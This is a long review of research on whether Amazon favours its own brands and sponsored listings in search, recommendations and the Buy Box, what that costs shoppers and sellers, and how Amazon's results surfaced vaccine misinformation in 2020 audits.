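The backpack result is the more informative of the two because Amazon's backpacks drew slightly less organic interest than their ratings would suggest, yet received twice as many sponsored recommendations as similar products. The regression left out price, and a low price may explain some of Amazon's success. But price could explain the difference between the organic and sponsored results only if it mattered much more in the sponsored lists.

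The study therefore gives good evidence that Amazon filled a large share of the sponsored slots with its own batteries, but it does not establish that Amazon got those slots on better terms than its rivals.

### The top of the search page

Search matters more than related items for many shoppers, and the first result matters most. In 2021, the news organisation The Markup published an investigation of the top result, with its methods described in *How We Analyzed Amazon’s Treatment of Its “Brands” in Search Results*. Its journalists ran 11,342 popular searches on Amazon's US site in January 2021, without logging in, and kept the 3,492 that returned at least one of Amazon's own brands or "exclusives" on the first page. Exclusives are brands that other companies develop and agree to sell only on Amazon, so the combined group is wider than private labels.

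| | Share of products on the page | Share of top spots |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon brands and exclusives | 5.8% | 19.5% |
| Competing brands, not sponsored | 76.9% | 20.8% |
| Sponsored products | 17.3% | 59.7% |

Amazon's spokesperson, Nell Rona, replied, "We do not favor our store brand products through search." Rona said that listings marked "featured from our brands" were "merchandising placements", not search results or advertisements.

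This distinction affects the result considerably, because 84% of the Amazon products in the top spot carried that mark. Without them, Amazon's products held the top spot in about 3% of searches, or 13% of the top spots that went to either Amazon's unmarked products or competing brands. Amazon's products made up about 7% of the non-sponsored products on the page, so their share of these top spots was still roughly twice their share of products, but most of the original gap came from the special placements.

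Shoppers had little reason to draw the same distinction. The placements appeared in the same grid as the other results and had no visible "sponsored" label, although the page's source code marked them as both search results and sponsored.

The Markup also tested whether quality could explain the ranking. In 65% of the cases where Amazon put its own product first, that product had a lower star rating than competing products further down the page. The journalists trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict which of the first two non-sponsored products ranked higher. Using only whether each product was an Amazon brand or exclusive, the model was right 71% of the time, compared with about 50% for a random guess. Adding star ratings, numbers of reviews and other features raised its accuracy only to 73%.

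This analysis left out price because package sizes varied too much for a fair comparison, and the journalists had no access to Amazon's records of clicks and sales. The special placements also counted as non-sponsored products, so the model probably learned partly that Amazon puts those placements first.

Few shoppers could have recognised all the Amazon brands and exclusives in the search results. Only 42% carried a disclosure label, and 37% had neither a label nor a familiar name such as Amazon Basics. In a survey of 1,000 US adults that The Markup commissioned from YouGov, about nine in ten did not know that Amazon owned Solimo or Goodthreads, two of its best-selling brands. Rona said that product pages identify such items as an "Amazon brand", but The Markup found those words for only 23% of the products Amazon owned.

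### What real shoppers saw

The Markup's searches were anonymous, but Amazon adjusts delivery times and advertisements to each customer. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay avoided this problem in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023) by recruiting frequent Amazon shoppers in the United States, who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The 2022 data cover 184 people, 3,019 searches and 228,281 results.

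Amazon's brands appeared in only a fifth of the searches. In those searches they cost $26 on average, compared with $38 for other products, and had more than twice as many ratings. One would therefore expect them to rank well. To see whether they ranked better than these advantages justified, the researchers estimated

rank = α × Amazon + β × sponsored + the effect of other features

"Amazon" is 1 for an Amazon brand and 0 for any other product, and "sponsored" works the same way. A rank of 1 is the top of the page, so a negative α means Amazon's brands appear higher than similar products. The other features include price, ratings, delivery speed, availability and how closely the product's title matches the search. The comparison is always between results of the same search.

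Dividing α by β expresses Amazon's advantage as a fraction of the advantage that comes with a sponsored listing:

| Comparison | Positions gained by Amazon brands | Positions gained by sponsored products | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before accounting for other features | 6.2 | 7.1 | 87% |
| After accounting for them | 3.8 | 6.6 | 59% |
| Also leaving out special carousels | 3.2 | 6.0 | 53% |
| Only searches with an Amazon brand | 2.9 | 8.3 | 35% |

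A final version of the test covered only the top ten places. An Amazon brand was 2.8 percentage points more likely to appear there than a similar product, and a sponsored product was 9.8 points more likely, so the Amazon brand's advantage was 29% of the sponsored product's. The paper concludes from the range of ratios across the versions of the test that Amazon's brands receive 30% to 60% of the prominence of sponsored products.

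To test whether Amazon's products ranked higher because shoppers prefer familiar brands, the researchers checked 86 other well-known brands, including Duracell and Pampers, and found that these had no clear advantage. But they could not observe how often people clicked on or bought each product, and they acknowledge that such figures might justify Amazon's higher positions. The study also did not measure whether shoppers were worse off, which Farronato and colleagues later examined in an experiment that hid Amazon's brands.

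### The change in October 2023

A product's underlying appeal usually changes slowly. If its ranking changes suddenly while its price and ratings stay much the same, the company has most likely changed how it ranks products. Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, used this reasoning to study what Amazon did as new European rules approached. The Digital Markets Act bans the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, from ranking their own products more favourably than similar products from other sellers. The European Commission named Amazon a gatekeeper on 6 September 2023 and gave it until March 2024 to comply.

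Waldfogel ran 100 common searches every week on 22 of Amazon's national sites from late June 2023 to March 2024. The usable data cover 8.2 million listings. Amazon's products ranked 24 positions higher on average than others in the same search, after adjusting for price, ratings, Prime eligibility and sponsorship. Among 142 other common brands, very few had an advantage that large.

The 24 positions are far more than the four in the browser-extension study, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Waldfogel collected about 150 results for each search, roughly twice the average for the volunteers' searches, so products had more room to move up or down. Waldfogel also adjusted for fewer features and had no measure of how well a product matched the search, so some of the 24 positions may reflect relevance rather than favouritism.

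The change in Amazon's advantage over time is harder to explain away. It was about 30 positions until the end of October 2023, then fell abruptly to about 20 and stayed there. The other brands that appeared most often, such as Logitech and Samsung, kept roughly the same positions throughout.

Most of the fall came from a change in which Amazon products appeared. Their share of all listings dropped by about a third, with the largest losses in the top 25 places. When Waldfogel followed the same product in the same search, it moved down only about two places.

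The European law was probably not the only influence. The change also occurred outside the European Union, which left no unaffected countries for comparison, and the US Federal Trade Commission had sued Amazon in September 2023. The timing still suggests Amazon was responding to pressure from regulators in general.

In its compliance report of March 2024, Amazon wrote that its ranking worked "in an unbiased manner" and did not take into account whether a product was its own. Waldfogel points out that if that is true, the earlier rankings, which ranked Amazon's products higher, must have been biased. Amazon could avoid this conclusion by arguing that the old rankings were fair and the new ones put its products too low, but that would contradict its own report.

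### A study that found almost no favouritism

Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2024), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, a paper first posted in 2023, reached a very different conclusion from data on Amazon's German, French and British sites between May 2020 and January 2021. They argued that a product's position in a few searches says little about how prominent it is across a whole shop. Instead, they used a measure of visibility:

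visibility of a product = Σ (searches for a term × chance of a click at the product's position) ÷ the same total for all products

The sum runs over about a million search terms. The chance of a click depends on the search term and the position, not on the product shown there, so it measures how good the position is. Suppose 500 people a day search for "camera batteries" and 10,000 search for "AA batteries", and that the chance of a click is 30% in first position and 10% in third. First position in the smaller search then gets 150 expected clicks a day, while third position in the larger one gets 1,000. The third-placed product therefore scores higher on visibility, even though it has the worse rank.

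One of the study's two comparisons followed 2,276 products for which Amazon was the default seller on some days and an outside seller was on others. Because the product was the same, its quality could not explain any difference in visibility. In a combined sample of bestsellers from the three countries, products were 1.6% more visible when Amazon was the seller, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The margin of error ranges from a 4% disadvantage to an advantage of about 7.5%. Amazon had a statistically significant advantage in only one of eight separate samples, the French bestsellers, where it was 4.9%.

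The other comparison matched 749 Amazon Basics products with similar private labels from outside sellers. After adjusting for price, ratings, number of reviews, sales rank and delivery, Jürgensmeier and Skiera estimated that Amazon's products were 46% to 50% less visible than they should have been. One possible explanation they give is that Amazon deliberately made products with its name on them less visible to avoid appearing to favour them.

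These results conflict less with the other studies than they seem to, because the visibility measure covers only organic search results. In sponsored results, Amazon Basics products were 2.9 times as visible as their rivals, which fits what Dash and colleagues found in India. The measure could also miss placements like those The Markup found, if the data-collection software classifies them as advertising.

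The result also depends on the adjustment for sales. Before any adjustments, Amazon Basics products were only about 10% less visible than their rivals. The gap grew to nearly 50% after adjustment because Amazon Basics products sold better and had 4.5 times as many reviews, so they should have been much more visible. This reasoning holds if the sales reflect what shoppers want. But if sponsored places brought in some of those sales, the adjustment counts the results of promotion as merit and could hide favouritism. Farronato and colleagues had the opposite problem, since they could not adjust for sales. The true figure for organic search may well lie between the two estimates.

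Jürgensmeier and Skiera also used a second kind of test to check whether Amazon's products sell less than others with the same visibility, as they would if they ranked too high. They again found no evidence of favouritism. Their results give good reason to doubt that Amazon lifts its own brands everywhere in organic search, although they come from Europe more than two years before the change that Waldfogel recorded.

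### Who gets the order?

Amazon can also favour itself when it sells other companies' brands. When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon's software picks one for the "Buy Box", the panel with the buttons for ordering. More than 80% of Amazon's sales go through it, so the seller picked usually gets the order.

Dash and colleagues (2024) recorded over 70,000 such choices in India, the United States, Germany and France. When Amazon competed, it won more than 80% of the time. In India, where Amazon may not sell directly, they counted its joint ventures as Amazon. At least one rival had a lower price in a quarter of Amazon's wins in the United States and India, compared with 12% in France and 14% in Germany.

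A higher price does not prove bias, since shoppers may trust Amazon more or want faster delivery. The researchers therefore showed 200 people the four cheapest offers for products that Amazon had won without having the lowest price. Participants chose Amazon's offer 31% of the time, while the software had chosen it more than 80% of the time for these products. The survey covered only 60 products, and Amazon was not the cheapest seller of any of them, so it provides little evidence about other products.

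*Steering in One Click* (Raval, 2022) examined hundreds of thousands of products in several countries. It found that the software that chooses the default offer gave substantial priority both to Amazon's own offers and to sellers that pay Amazon to store and deliver their goods. The priority for sellers using the delivery service had a much larger effect than the priority for Amazon's own offers, both on the default price and on outside sellers' chances of being chosen. An outside seller can therefore improve its chances, but may have to pay Amazon for storage and delivery to do so.

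Other evidence is more favourable to Amazon. Hourly records for electric cookers, deep fryers, microwaves and luggage from September 2017 to December 2018 show that a high price reduced the chance of becoming the default seller for both Amazon and outside sellers. When Amazon and an outside seller charged the same, the Buy Box favoured Amazon at some price levels and the outside seller at others. Sellers that had poor reputations or offered goods only occasionally could not win the Buy Box even with much lower prices, so a preference for reliable sellers may explain some cases where the cheapest offer lost. Lee and Musolff modelled the whole marketplace and likewise concluded that the tilt towards Amazon mostly reflected shoppers' preferences.

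Seller ratings further complicate the question because Amazon influences them. When Amazon delivers an order and the buyer complains only about the delivery, it crosses out the review and excludes it from the seller's score. Dash and colleagues found that Amazon had crossed out more than half of the reviews with three stars or fewer for sellers that used its full storage and delivery service. Sellers that handled their own deliveries never had this benefit.

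Crossing out reviews that complain about late deliveries by Amazon's service is fair to the sellers, who did not cause the delays, but the buyers' parcels are still late. When the crossed-out reviews were counted, sellers using Amazon's service went from having the best ratings to having worse ones than independent shippers in India, the United States and Germany. In a survey in India, 54% of participants chose Amazon's affiliated sellers when shown the original ratings, but only 29% did when shown the corrected ones. Studies that treat seller ratings as a neutral measure of quality may therefore miss part of Amazon's advantage.

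Amazon sometimes shows no default seller, a practice known as Buy Box suppression. Gleason, Zhang and Wilson (2026) study its effects, including how competitors' prices respond, in *Determinants and Effects of Buy Box Suppression on Amazon*. They note that researchers have studied Amazon much less than Google, Facebook or X, and that most work on Amazon has concerned either the default seller or self-preferencing.

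### The same products in two countries

To separate favouritism from popularity, researchers can look for cases where Amazon's incentive to promote a product changes while the product stays the same. Chen and Tsai did this with the "Frequently bought together" lists and found that a product was eight percentage points less likely to appear when Amazon ran out of stock and so lost that incentive.

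In *What's In the Box?*, Dendorfer and Seibel (2025) compared Amazon's US and Canadian sites. Between January and March 2025, they collected the pages of 14,610 products on both sites. Many of these pages have a box, usually headed "Similar items to consider", that suggests an alternative product.

| | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Basics products that appeared in a box | 82.4% | 76.6% |
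| Other products that appeared in a box | 0% | 5.6% |
| Amazon Basics pages with a box | 0% | 29.3% |
| Other pages with a box | 32.6% | 54.2% |

In Canada, the box promoted only Amazon Basics products and never appeared on Amazon Basics pages, where it might have sent shoppers to a rival. Differences in taste could explain a modest gap between Canada and the US, but hardly the complete absence of rivals from the Canadian boxes, especially as the products were the same and had similar ratings and prices in both countries. Dendorfer and Seibel also estimate that rival products shown in the US box but not in the Canadian one sold 22% less in Canada than their sales elsewhere would suggest.

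They chose searches that were likely to return Amazon Basics products, so these percentages do not describe Amazon's whole catalogue. They also counted only the boxes on pages they had collected, so they may have missed products that appeared in boxes elsewhere. Because they compared results with the US site, they could not measure any favouritism that exists in both countries.

Dendorfer and Seibel suggest two reasons for the difference. Amazon Basics may be less popular in Canada, which would give Amazon more reason to promote it there, or Amazon may have felt more pressure from regulators in the United States. The second explanation would fit Waldfogel's finding that Amazon changed its search results soon after regulators acted. But Waldfogel saw that change on sites around the world, whereas in early 2025 Amazon was still running the box differently in Canada and the United States.

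## Does self-preferencing harm shoppers and sellers?

Even where Amazon favours its own products, shoppers lose only if they would have been better off with the displaced products. To find out, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, hid Amazon's brands from some shoppers on its US site and compared their choices with those of other shoppers.

### Shopping without Amazon's brands

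Between mid-June and early October 2023, the researchers recruited American adults through Facebook advertisements. Participants had to shop on Amazon at least two or three times a month, mainly on a computer and in the Chrome browser. In all, 2,063 people installed a browser extension, which randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

- **Control:** participants saw Amazon as usual.
- **Hide Amazon:** the extension removed Amazon's brands from search results and most other pages, and the products below moved up to fill the gaps.
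- **Hide Random:** the extension counted the Amazon brands on a page and removed the same number of products at random. This group shows what happens when shoppers simply have fewer products to choose from.

Next, 1,579 participants each picked six everyday products, such as batteries, socks or paper towels. To encourage realistic choices, the researchers bought one in three participants one of the products they had picked and gave them whatever was left of $50 as a gift card. The extension stayed in place for eight more weeks of ordinary shopping, and 903 people finished the study.

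| Products chosen in categories with Amazon brands | Control | Hide Amazon | Hide Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon brands | 9% | 2% | 10% |
| Major outside brands | 43% | 47% | 42% |
| Average price | $21.16 | $20.58 | $20.67 |
| Average star rating | 4.60 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| Average number of ratings | 27,718 | 19,085 | 26,024 |

People who could not see Amazon's brands chose products with similar prices and star ratings but far fewer reviews. They did not search more or open more product pages. Over the following eight weeks, Amazon received about 54% of visits to the retail sites that the extension tracked, whether or not the extension hid Amazon's brands. Among the 158 people who received a product and rated it, satisfaction was about the same in both groups.

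The difference in reviews is hard to interpret because reviews can reflect prominent placement as well as quality. Farronato and colleagues found that, from the start, Amazon's brands receive reviews faster than similar products do.

These averages also understate the effect on the people who switched, because hiding Amazon's brands changed only about 8 choices in 100. The data are consistent with an average price increase of up to about $0.70 relative to the Hide Random group, which would be about $8 for each person who switched. Relative to the control group, the upper limit is about $2 for each person who switched.

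### What the missing brands were worth

The experiment shows what people chose, but a shopper can pick a similar product and still like it less. To estimate that loss in money, the researchers fitted a model to the choices. In simplified form, the value of a product to a shopper is

v = x + ζA − αp − γ ln(r) + ε

Here x is the value of features such as ratings and delivery, and A is 1 for an Amazon brand and 0 otherwise. The term ζ is the shopper's taste for Amazon brands, which differs from person to person. The price is p, the product's position in the results is r, and α and γ set how much each matters. The term ε is the part the model treats as random.

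The experiment helped the researchers estimate γ. Because the extension moved some products up the page at random, they could separate the effect of a high position from the effect of the quality that had led to it. Each accounted for about half of the link between a product's rank and its appeal.

On average, shoppers valued an Amazon brand about as much as a lesser-known brand and somewhat less than a major one. Tastes varied, however, and people with children or who had bought Amazon brands before liked them more. The model gave these estimates for the 19 categories with Amazon brands:

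| Change in the model | Consumer surplus per search | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $3.23 | |
| Remove Amazon's brands | $3.06 | −5.4% |
| Remove them but hold other prices fixed | $3.08 | −4.8% |
| Remove as many products at random | $3.14 | −3.0% |
| Move Amazon's brands down six places | $3.22 | −0.3% |

These figures come from the September 2025 revision. In the August 2025 version, Farronato and colleagues put the loss from removing Amazon's brands at 5.5%, and MacKay (2026) gave the same figure in a seminar abstract for the paper. About a tenth of the loss comes from other sellers raising their prices slightly. The rest comes mostly from some shoppers losing products they preferred. The loss was largest for batteries and acid reducers and smallest for moisturisers, the only category where removing random products did more harm than removing Amazon's brands.

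### Why demotion does not help in the model

Removing Amazon's brands is a much bigger change than ranking them fairly. To test a fairer ranking, the researchers first estimated how much higher Amazon's brands ranked than similar products in the organic results. The gap was about six places after adjusting for the features shoppers can see, and about five after also adjusting for hidden appeal, which the researchers inferred with their model from shoppers' choices. Moving the brands down by either amount reduced consumer surplus by 0.30% or 0.26%, which is about one cent per search.

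Correcting a bias can fail to help, as an invented example shows. Ten shoppers are looking for batteries, and the figures are each product's value to them minus its price.

| Product | Four shoppers | Other six shoppers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, an outside brand | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| C, an outside brand | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| A, Amazon's brand | $5.00 | $0 | $2.00 |

Four people want A, six want B and nobody wants C. If A is in second place, a regulator could fairly object to its ranking above C because C is worth more to the average shopper. Yet moving A down to third makes four people scroll further and saves nobody any effort. In real search results, some of the products that move up have buyers, so the gains and losses nearly cancel out.

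This result depends on the assumption that a low position only adds effort for the shopper. A high position might also mislead people into thinking a product is better than it is, and demotion could then help them in a way the model doesn't count. When the researchers left effort out of the welfare calculation, removing Amazon's brands still lowered shoppers' welfare by 4.6%. The demotion result is more sensitive to this assumption because demotion changes only a product's position.

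### How far the result reaches

The participants were frequent Amazon customers who shopped on computers. Phones show fewer products at once, so a product's position may matter more there. The products studied were household staples with many close substitutes. Farronato and colleagues warn that competition may work differently for goods such as specialist cameras, where new designs matter more than low costs.

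The researchers could not independently measure how strongly shoppers respond to price, so they set the average price elasticity at −5 to match the profit margins that Amazon sellers had reported in a survey. At that elasticity, a 1% price increase cuts a product's sales by about 5%. The dollar figures and predicted price increases depend directly on this choice. The percentage losses should be less sensitive to it, since a different elasticity would change the surplus both with and without Amazon's brands. Participants had to pick something from Amazon, so the researchers used visits to other retailers to estimate how often people would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

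The shopping tasks took place before Amazon's own-brand advantage in search fell at the end of October 2023, although some participants' eight weeks of ordinary shopping ran past that date. The demotion estimate therefore applies to the earlier ranking and can't show whether shoppers gained from the change Amazon made.

One of the authors, Andrey Fradkin, became an Amazon employee on 11 August 2025. According to the paper's disclosure, the team had completed the research before then and has not discussed later changes to the paper with him. The authors' universities funded the work. The team registered its plan for analysing the experiment in advance, which limits the room for choosing convenient results, but the plan did not cover the welfare model.

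The model's main limitation is that only prices can adjust. Sellers can't enter or leave the market, improve their products or change their advertising. The experiment also left most advertisements in place, so it offers little evidence on whether shoppers would be better off without them.

### Are sponsored results worse?

*Sponsored is the New Organic* (Dash, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) covers 4,800 searches on Amazon's sites in the United States, India, Germany and France. Sponsored products made up nearly 30% of the results, and at least one appeared above the first organic result in about 85% of searches.

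The researchers judged the relevance of these top advertisements by looking for the same products in Amazon's organic ranking. In one set of US searches, 65% of the advertised products did not appear in the first three pages of organic results, and in a larger set 46% did not. The top sponsored products cost more on average than the same number of top organic ones in 71% to 81% of cases, depending on the country, and at least one and a half times as much in more than half of cases. Star ratings did not differ consistently. In the larger set, the sponsored products were rated lower than the organic ones in 49% of US searches and 59% of French ones.

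A low organic rank does not prove that a product is bad, since a good new product may rank low only because few people have bought it yet. The price comparison also does not account for package size.

In *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising*, Yu (2024) used data on more than a million Amazon searches from 2022 and found a smaller price gap of 16%. The top sponsored products were newer than the top organic ones and, according to Yu's slides, had 83% fewer reviews. Advertising therefore gives less established products a chance to be seen, although Yu estimates that shoppers get less value from them on average. The advertised products cost less to supply, but advertising fees more than cancelled out the savings.

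Yu then modelled what would happen if organic results replaced all the advertisements:

| Effect of removing advertisements | Commission stays at 15.6% | Commission rises to 20.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus | +12.6% | −4.3% |
| Sellers' profits | +14.1% | −8.4% |
| Amazon's revenue | −14.8% | about −7% |

In the model, Amazon raises its commission if there are no advertisements. When Amazon does sell advertisements, a higher commission leaves sellers with less money to bid for them, which reduces Amazon's advertising income and gives it a reason to keep the commission low.

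The harm from a ban therefore depends on Amazon responding with a much higher commission. Yu infers Amazon's aims by assuming that its current commission is the best one for Amazon, and the estimate would change if rivals or regulators held the commission down. Even with the higher commission, shoppers gained from a ban in nearly 40% of markets. Yu also finds that shoppers and sellers would both do best with some sponsored places, but fewer than Amazon's usual 12 out of 60, so a cap would serve them better than a ban.

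Experiments on other shopping sites give more direct evidence, but their results conflict. *Does Sponsored Search Advertising Augment Organic Search?* describes a test in which an unnamed platform hid all search advertisements from 3% of visitors. The advertisements took sales from organic listings and reduced the total number of purchases. The platform still profited from them, because its advertising income exceeded the commissions it lost.

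Columbia Business School's *Online Shopping Insights* (2025) reports on an eight-day experiment with about 1.2 million users of the large online marketplace Flipkart. Raising the share of sponsored results from 16% to 26% did not noticeably change shoppers' behaviour. Advertised clothes and shoes sold better than unadvertised ones, while advertised electronics sold worse. One possible reason is that search engines can easily match a request for a particular type of charger but are poor at identifying which shoes are in fashion.

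The two experiments tested different things. Flipkart's users always saw some advertisements, so the test could not show whether they would have been better off with none. Eight days is also too short to see whether people gradually lose patience with a shop.

### What visibility costs sellers

Sellers on Amazon bid in auctions for sponsored places and pay each time someone clicks, whether or not that person buys. The winner of each place pays the next-highest bid. Amazon also charges a commission on each sale, usually 15% or 17% for the products Yu studied.

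In a hypothetical example, a seller pays $0.80 a click to advertise a $40 product, and one click in ten leads to a sale. The advertising costs $8 per sale and a 15% commission adds $6, so Amazon receives 35% of the price before any charges for storage and delivery. Sellers' actual total spending is large. Yu puts Amazon's advertising revenue at less than $3 billion in 2016 and $47 billion in 2023. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reports $19.64 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, up 11% on a year earlier. These totals cover all of Amazon's advertising, not only sponsored search results.

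Sellers do not always benefit from advertising. UC Riverside (2023) describes research led by Mingyu Joo in which shoppers tended to distrust sponsored listings and often preferred organic ones near the top of the results. In the model by Farronato and colleagues, a sponsored label also made a product less appealing, by about as much as a $2 price increase would, when position and visible features were the same.

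Sellers may have little choice but to advertise if they can't reach shoppers any other way. In its case against Amazon, the US Federal Trade Commission cites internal experiments in which advertised products were 46 times as likely to attract clicks as others. Even a seller who already ranks well may therefore have to advertise to stay visible above competitors' ads.

### Do rivals lose sales or stop investing?

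The Markup cites a 2021 industry report in which half of sellers said that Amazon's products competed directly with theirs. The experiment gives a rough idea of how many sales are at stake. In the categories with Amazon brands, other brands' share of choices rose from about 91% to 98% when the extension hid Amazon's, so they gained about 8% more sales as a group. A fairer ranking would move fewer sales, because it would still show Amazon's brands.

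Sellers can suffer badly without shoppers immediately paying more. In 2018, Amazon and Apple agreed to restrict outside sellers of Apple products and give Amazon privileged access to those products. In a preliminary draft, *Demand Steering and Market Selection*, Li and Shakhgildyan (2026) found that the number of sellers offering iPads on Amazon then fell by nearly 90% and the number of products by more than half. Yet the sellers' departure did not by itself raise prices. This is an extreme case because the agreement shut sellers out instead of ranking them lower.

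Critics of self-preferencing worry most about its long-term effects. Dash and colleagues explain in their 2024 antitrust article that preferential treatment can discourage innovation and drive independent sellers out of the market. For example, a battery maker might consider spending $100,000 to develop a better charger that earns $4 per sale. If it expects to sell 30,000 chargers, it will earn $120,000, enough to justify the project. If poor placement would reduce those sales by a fifth, it will earn only $96,000 and will not go ahead. Because the charger is never sold, an experiment with existing products can't measure what shoppers have lost.

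The opposite effect is also possible. Dash and colleagues point out that when a platform favours its own products, it keeps more of the gains from improving them, so it may invest more and charge less. The experiment, the iPad study and Yu's model do not measure investment by the platform or by sellers. The long-run harm is plausible, but there is not yet good evidence of its size.

Some harm could also come sooner. In Duke Fuqua's *Why Amazon's Private Labels Hurt Consumers More than Third-Party Sellers*, Professor Amaldoss argues that Amazon often weakens price competition when it puts its own product in the top advertising slot, and that this hurts shoppers more than other sellers. Farronato and colleagues found that the presence of Amazon's brands slightly lowered other products' prices, but their model did not include competition for advertising slots, so the two results do not contradict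 each other.

### Don't supermarkets do the same?

Supermarkets have long sold their own brands and given them good shelf space. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, defends the practice in *History Shows How Private Labels and Self-Preferencing Help Consumers* (2022). It reports that private labels make up about a sixth of packaged-goods sales, cost 20% to 30% less than brand-name alternatives, and are often placed at eye level in shops.

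One reason for the lower prices is that a private label can avoid a double markup. Suppose a manufacturer makes soap for $4 and sells it to a shop for $6, and the shop charges $8. A shop that makes the same soap itself can charge $7 and earn $3 instead of $2. ITIF's *No, Digital Platforms Competing With Third-Party Services Is Not Anticompetitive* (2026) applies this argument to Amazon Basics, in reply to legal scholar Lina Khan's proposal to ban digital platforms from selling consumer products. The experiment gives ITIF some support, since such a ban would roughly amount to removing Amazon's brands, which the model predicts would hurt shoppers in the short run.

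Supermarkets also charge suppliers for shelf space. Yu treats these slotting fees as the offline equivalent of sponsored listings. Economists disagree about whether the fees help or harm competition, so the comparison doesn't settle whether Amazon's advertising is harmless.

Product placement can also matter more on a search page than on a supermarket shelf. Mike Black of the e-commerce company Profitero points out in Modern Retail (2021) that supermarket shoppers can easily see dozens of other products even when the shop's own brand has the best spot. But Amazon has said that 70% of its customers never go past the first page of search results. Amazon has about 40% of US online retail sales, according to Yu, so a seller who loses visibility there can't easily make up the sales on another site.

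The supermarket comparison is more convincing for private labels than for advertising. Amazon's brands made up only about 2.5% of the items in the participants' order histories, whereas private labels make up almost 20% of products sold in physical shops. Sponsored products filled nearly 30% of the search results that Dash and colleagues collected, so paid placement, if harmful, could affect many more purchases than favouritism towards Amazon's own brands.

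## Do online shops recommend products that spread false health claims?

Online shops sell books, clothing and remedies that make false claims about health, and they earn money on each sale. A ranking based on expected sales does not penalize products for false claims. Two audits found that Amazon displayed vaccine misinformation prominently in 2020. It is much less clear what shoppers see today, because Amazon has changed some of its rules and later studies have not repeated the tests.

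### What vaccine searches returned

Juneja and Mitra (2021), in *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation*, took 48 queries on ten vaccine topics from Google Trends and Amazon's search suggestions. Each day for 15 days in May 2020, a program entered every query on Amazon without logging in and saved the top ten results under each of five sort orders: "featured" (the default), lowest price, highest price, average customer review and newest arrival. This produced 36,000 search results, which contained 3,180 distinct products.

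The researchers sorted the products into three main groups:

- **Promoting:** products that discourage vaccination, offer alternatives such as homeopathy, or make other false health claims. This group includes supplements that claim to treat a disease without approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).
- **Debunking:** products that argue against such claims, encourage vaccination or explain how vaccines work.
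- **Neutral:** medicines, thermometers and other health products that fit neither description.

In the search results, 10.47% of products promoted misinformation, 8.99% debunked it and 40.81% were neutral. Most of the misleading products were printed books or e-books, but about an eighth were clothing, such as T-shirts with anti-vaccine slogans, and a tenth were health and personal care items. The researchers regard their count of misleading products as a minimum because they did not check whether ordinary medicines work as claimed.

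These percentages appear to count each product once, however often it came up. To measure how prominent the misleading products were, Juneja and Mitra gave each result a score s of +1 for promoting misinformation, −1 for debunking it and 0 for anything else. They then calculated

B(r) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sᵣ) / r

which is the average score of the first r results. The average of B(1), B(2) and so on down the list is the "output bias". It gives more weight to the top results, because they enter every average. The "input bias" is the plain average of all the scores, and subtracting it from the output bias leaves the part that comes from the order.

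Suppose a search returns one promoting, one neutral and one debunking product, in that order. The input bias is (1 + 0 − 1) / 3 = 0, so the selection is balanced. But B(1) = 1, B(2) = 0.5 and B(3) = 0, which gives an output bias of 0.5, all of it from ranking the misleading product first.

Averaged over all queries, the selection and ranking of products were biased towards misinformation under every sort option except newest arrivals. The bias was strongest when the program sorted by customer reviews. Buyers had evidently rated the misleading products highly, so a shopper who used reviews to find a trustworthy book would have seen more misinformation.

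Some queries were close to requests for misinformation. "Vaccination is not immunization" had the maximum output bias of 1 in three sort orders, but someone who types that probably wants anti-vaccine books. The results for the single word "vaccine" are harder to defend. Their bias reached 0.99 in at least one sort order, meaning that nearly all of the top ten products promoted misinformation. Juneja and Mitra did not report neutral and loaded queries separately, so the 10.47% figure does not show what an open-minded shopper would typically have seen.

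### From one misleading book to the next

The program also opened the pages of the top three results and recorded the first product in each of five recommendation lists, such as "Frequently bought together". This produced 16,815 recommendations of 1,853 distinct products, of which 12.95% promoted misinformation and only 2% debunked it.

The misleading products were also recommended unusually often. The average score was 0.109 when each product counted once, but 0.417 when a product counted each time it was recommended. For the average to be that high, at least 41.7% of the recommendations must have promoted misinformation.

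In all five lists, the pages of misleading products recommended more misinformation than other pages did. In four of the lists, the pages of debunking products also recommended more misinformation than those of neutral products, so a shopper looking at a pro-vaccine book could be one click away from an anti-vaccine one. The sponsored lists included 98 distinct misleading products, so their sellers could also reach shoppers through advertising.

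### A week of clicking on misleading books

Juneja and Mitra ran their second experiment in August 2020 with 40 sock puppets, the automated accounts described earlier. Most accounts acted on one book a day for seven days, and each account's books were all misleading, all neutral or all debunking. Some accounts only searched for the book, while others also clicked on it, added it to the cart or marked a positive review as helpful. Others followed authors or searched for the books on Google.

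Only the accounts that clicked on products got personalised homepages. Accounts that clicked on misleading books saw more misinformation there than accounts that clicked on neutral or debunking books, a pattern known as a filter bubble. By the fourth day, every homepage product examined for the click-only accounts promoted misinformation.

Accounts that added the misleading books to the cart had less misinformation on their homepages than accounts that only clicked on them. Juneja and Mitra suggest that Amazon promotes such products more when a shopper has shown interest but no intention to buy. That is plausible, since a shop has less reason to suggest alternatives to someone who has already chosen. However, adding a product to the cart also brings up an extra homepage list, "Inspired by your shopping trends", which may have lowered the share of misinformation. The result also comes from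 only two accounts for each action, and the reported statistical tests compare types of book rather than the effects of clicking and adding to the cart.

### Another audit of the same shop

Hussein and Eldardiry (2020), in *Investigating Misinformation in Online Marketplaces*, ran a similar test with fewer accounts over a longer period. Twelve accounts browsed products or added them to a wish list or cart every day for two weeks, and a thirteenth only searched. The team collected about 526,000 search results and 182,000 homepage recommendations.

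| | Hussein and Eldardiry | Juneja and Mitra |
|---|---|---|
| Automated accounts | 13 | 40 |
| Search queries | 29 | 48 |
| Days of account activity | 14 | 7 |
| Homepage after acting on misleading products | More misinformation | More misinformation |
| Clicking compared with adding to the cart | No significant difference | More misinformation after clicking |
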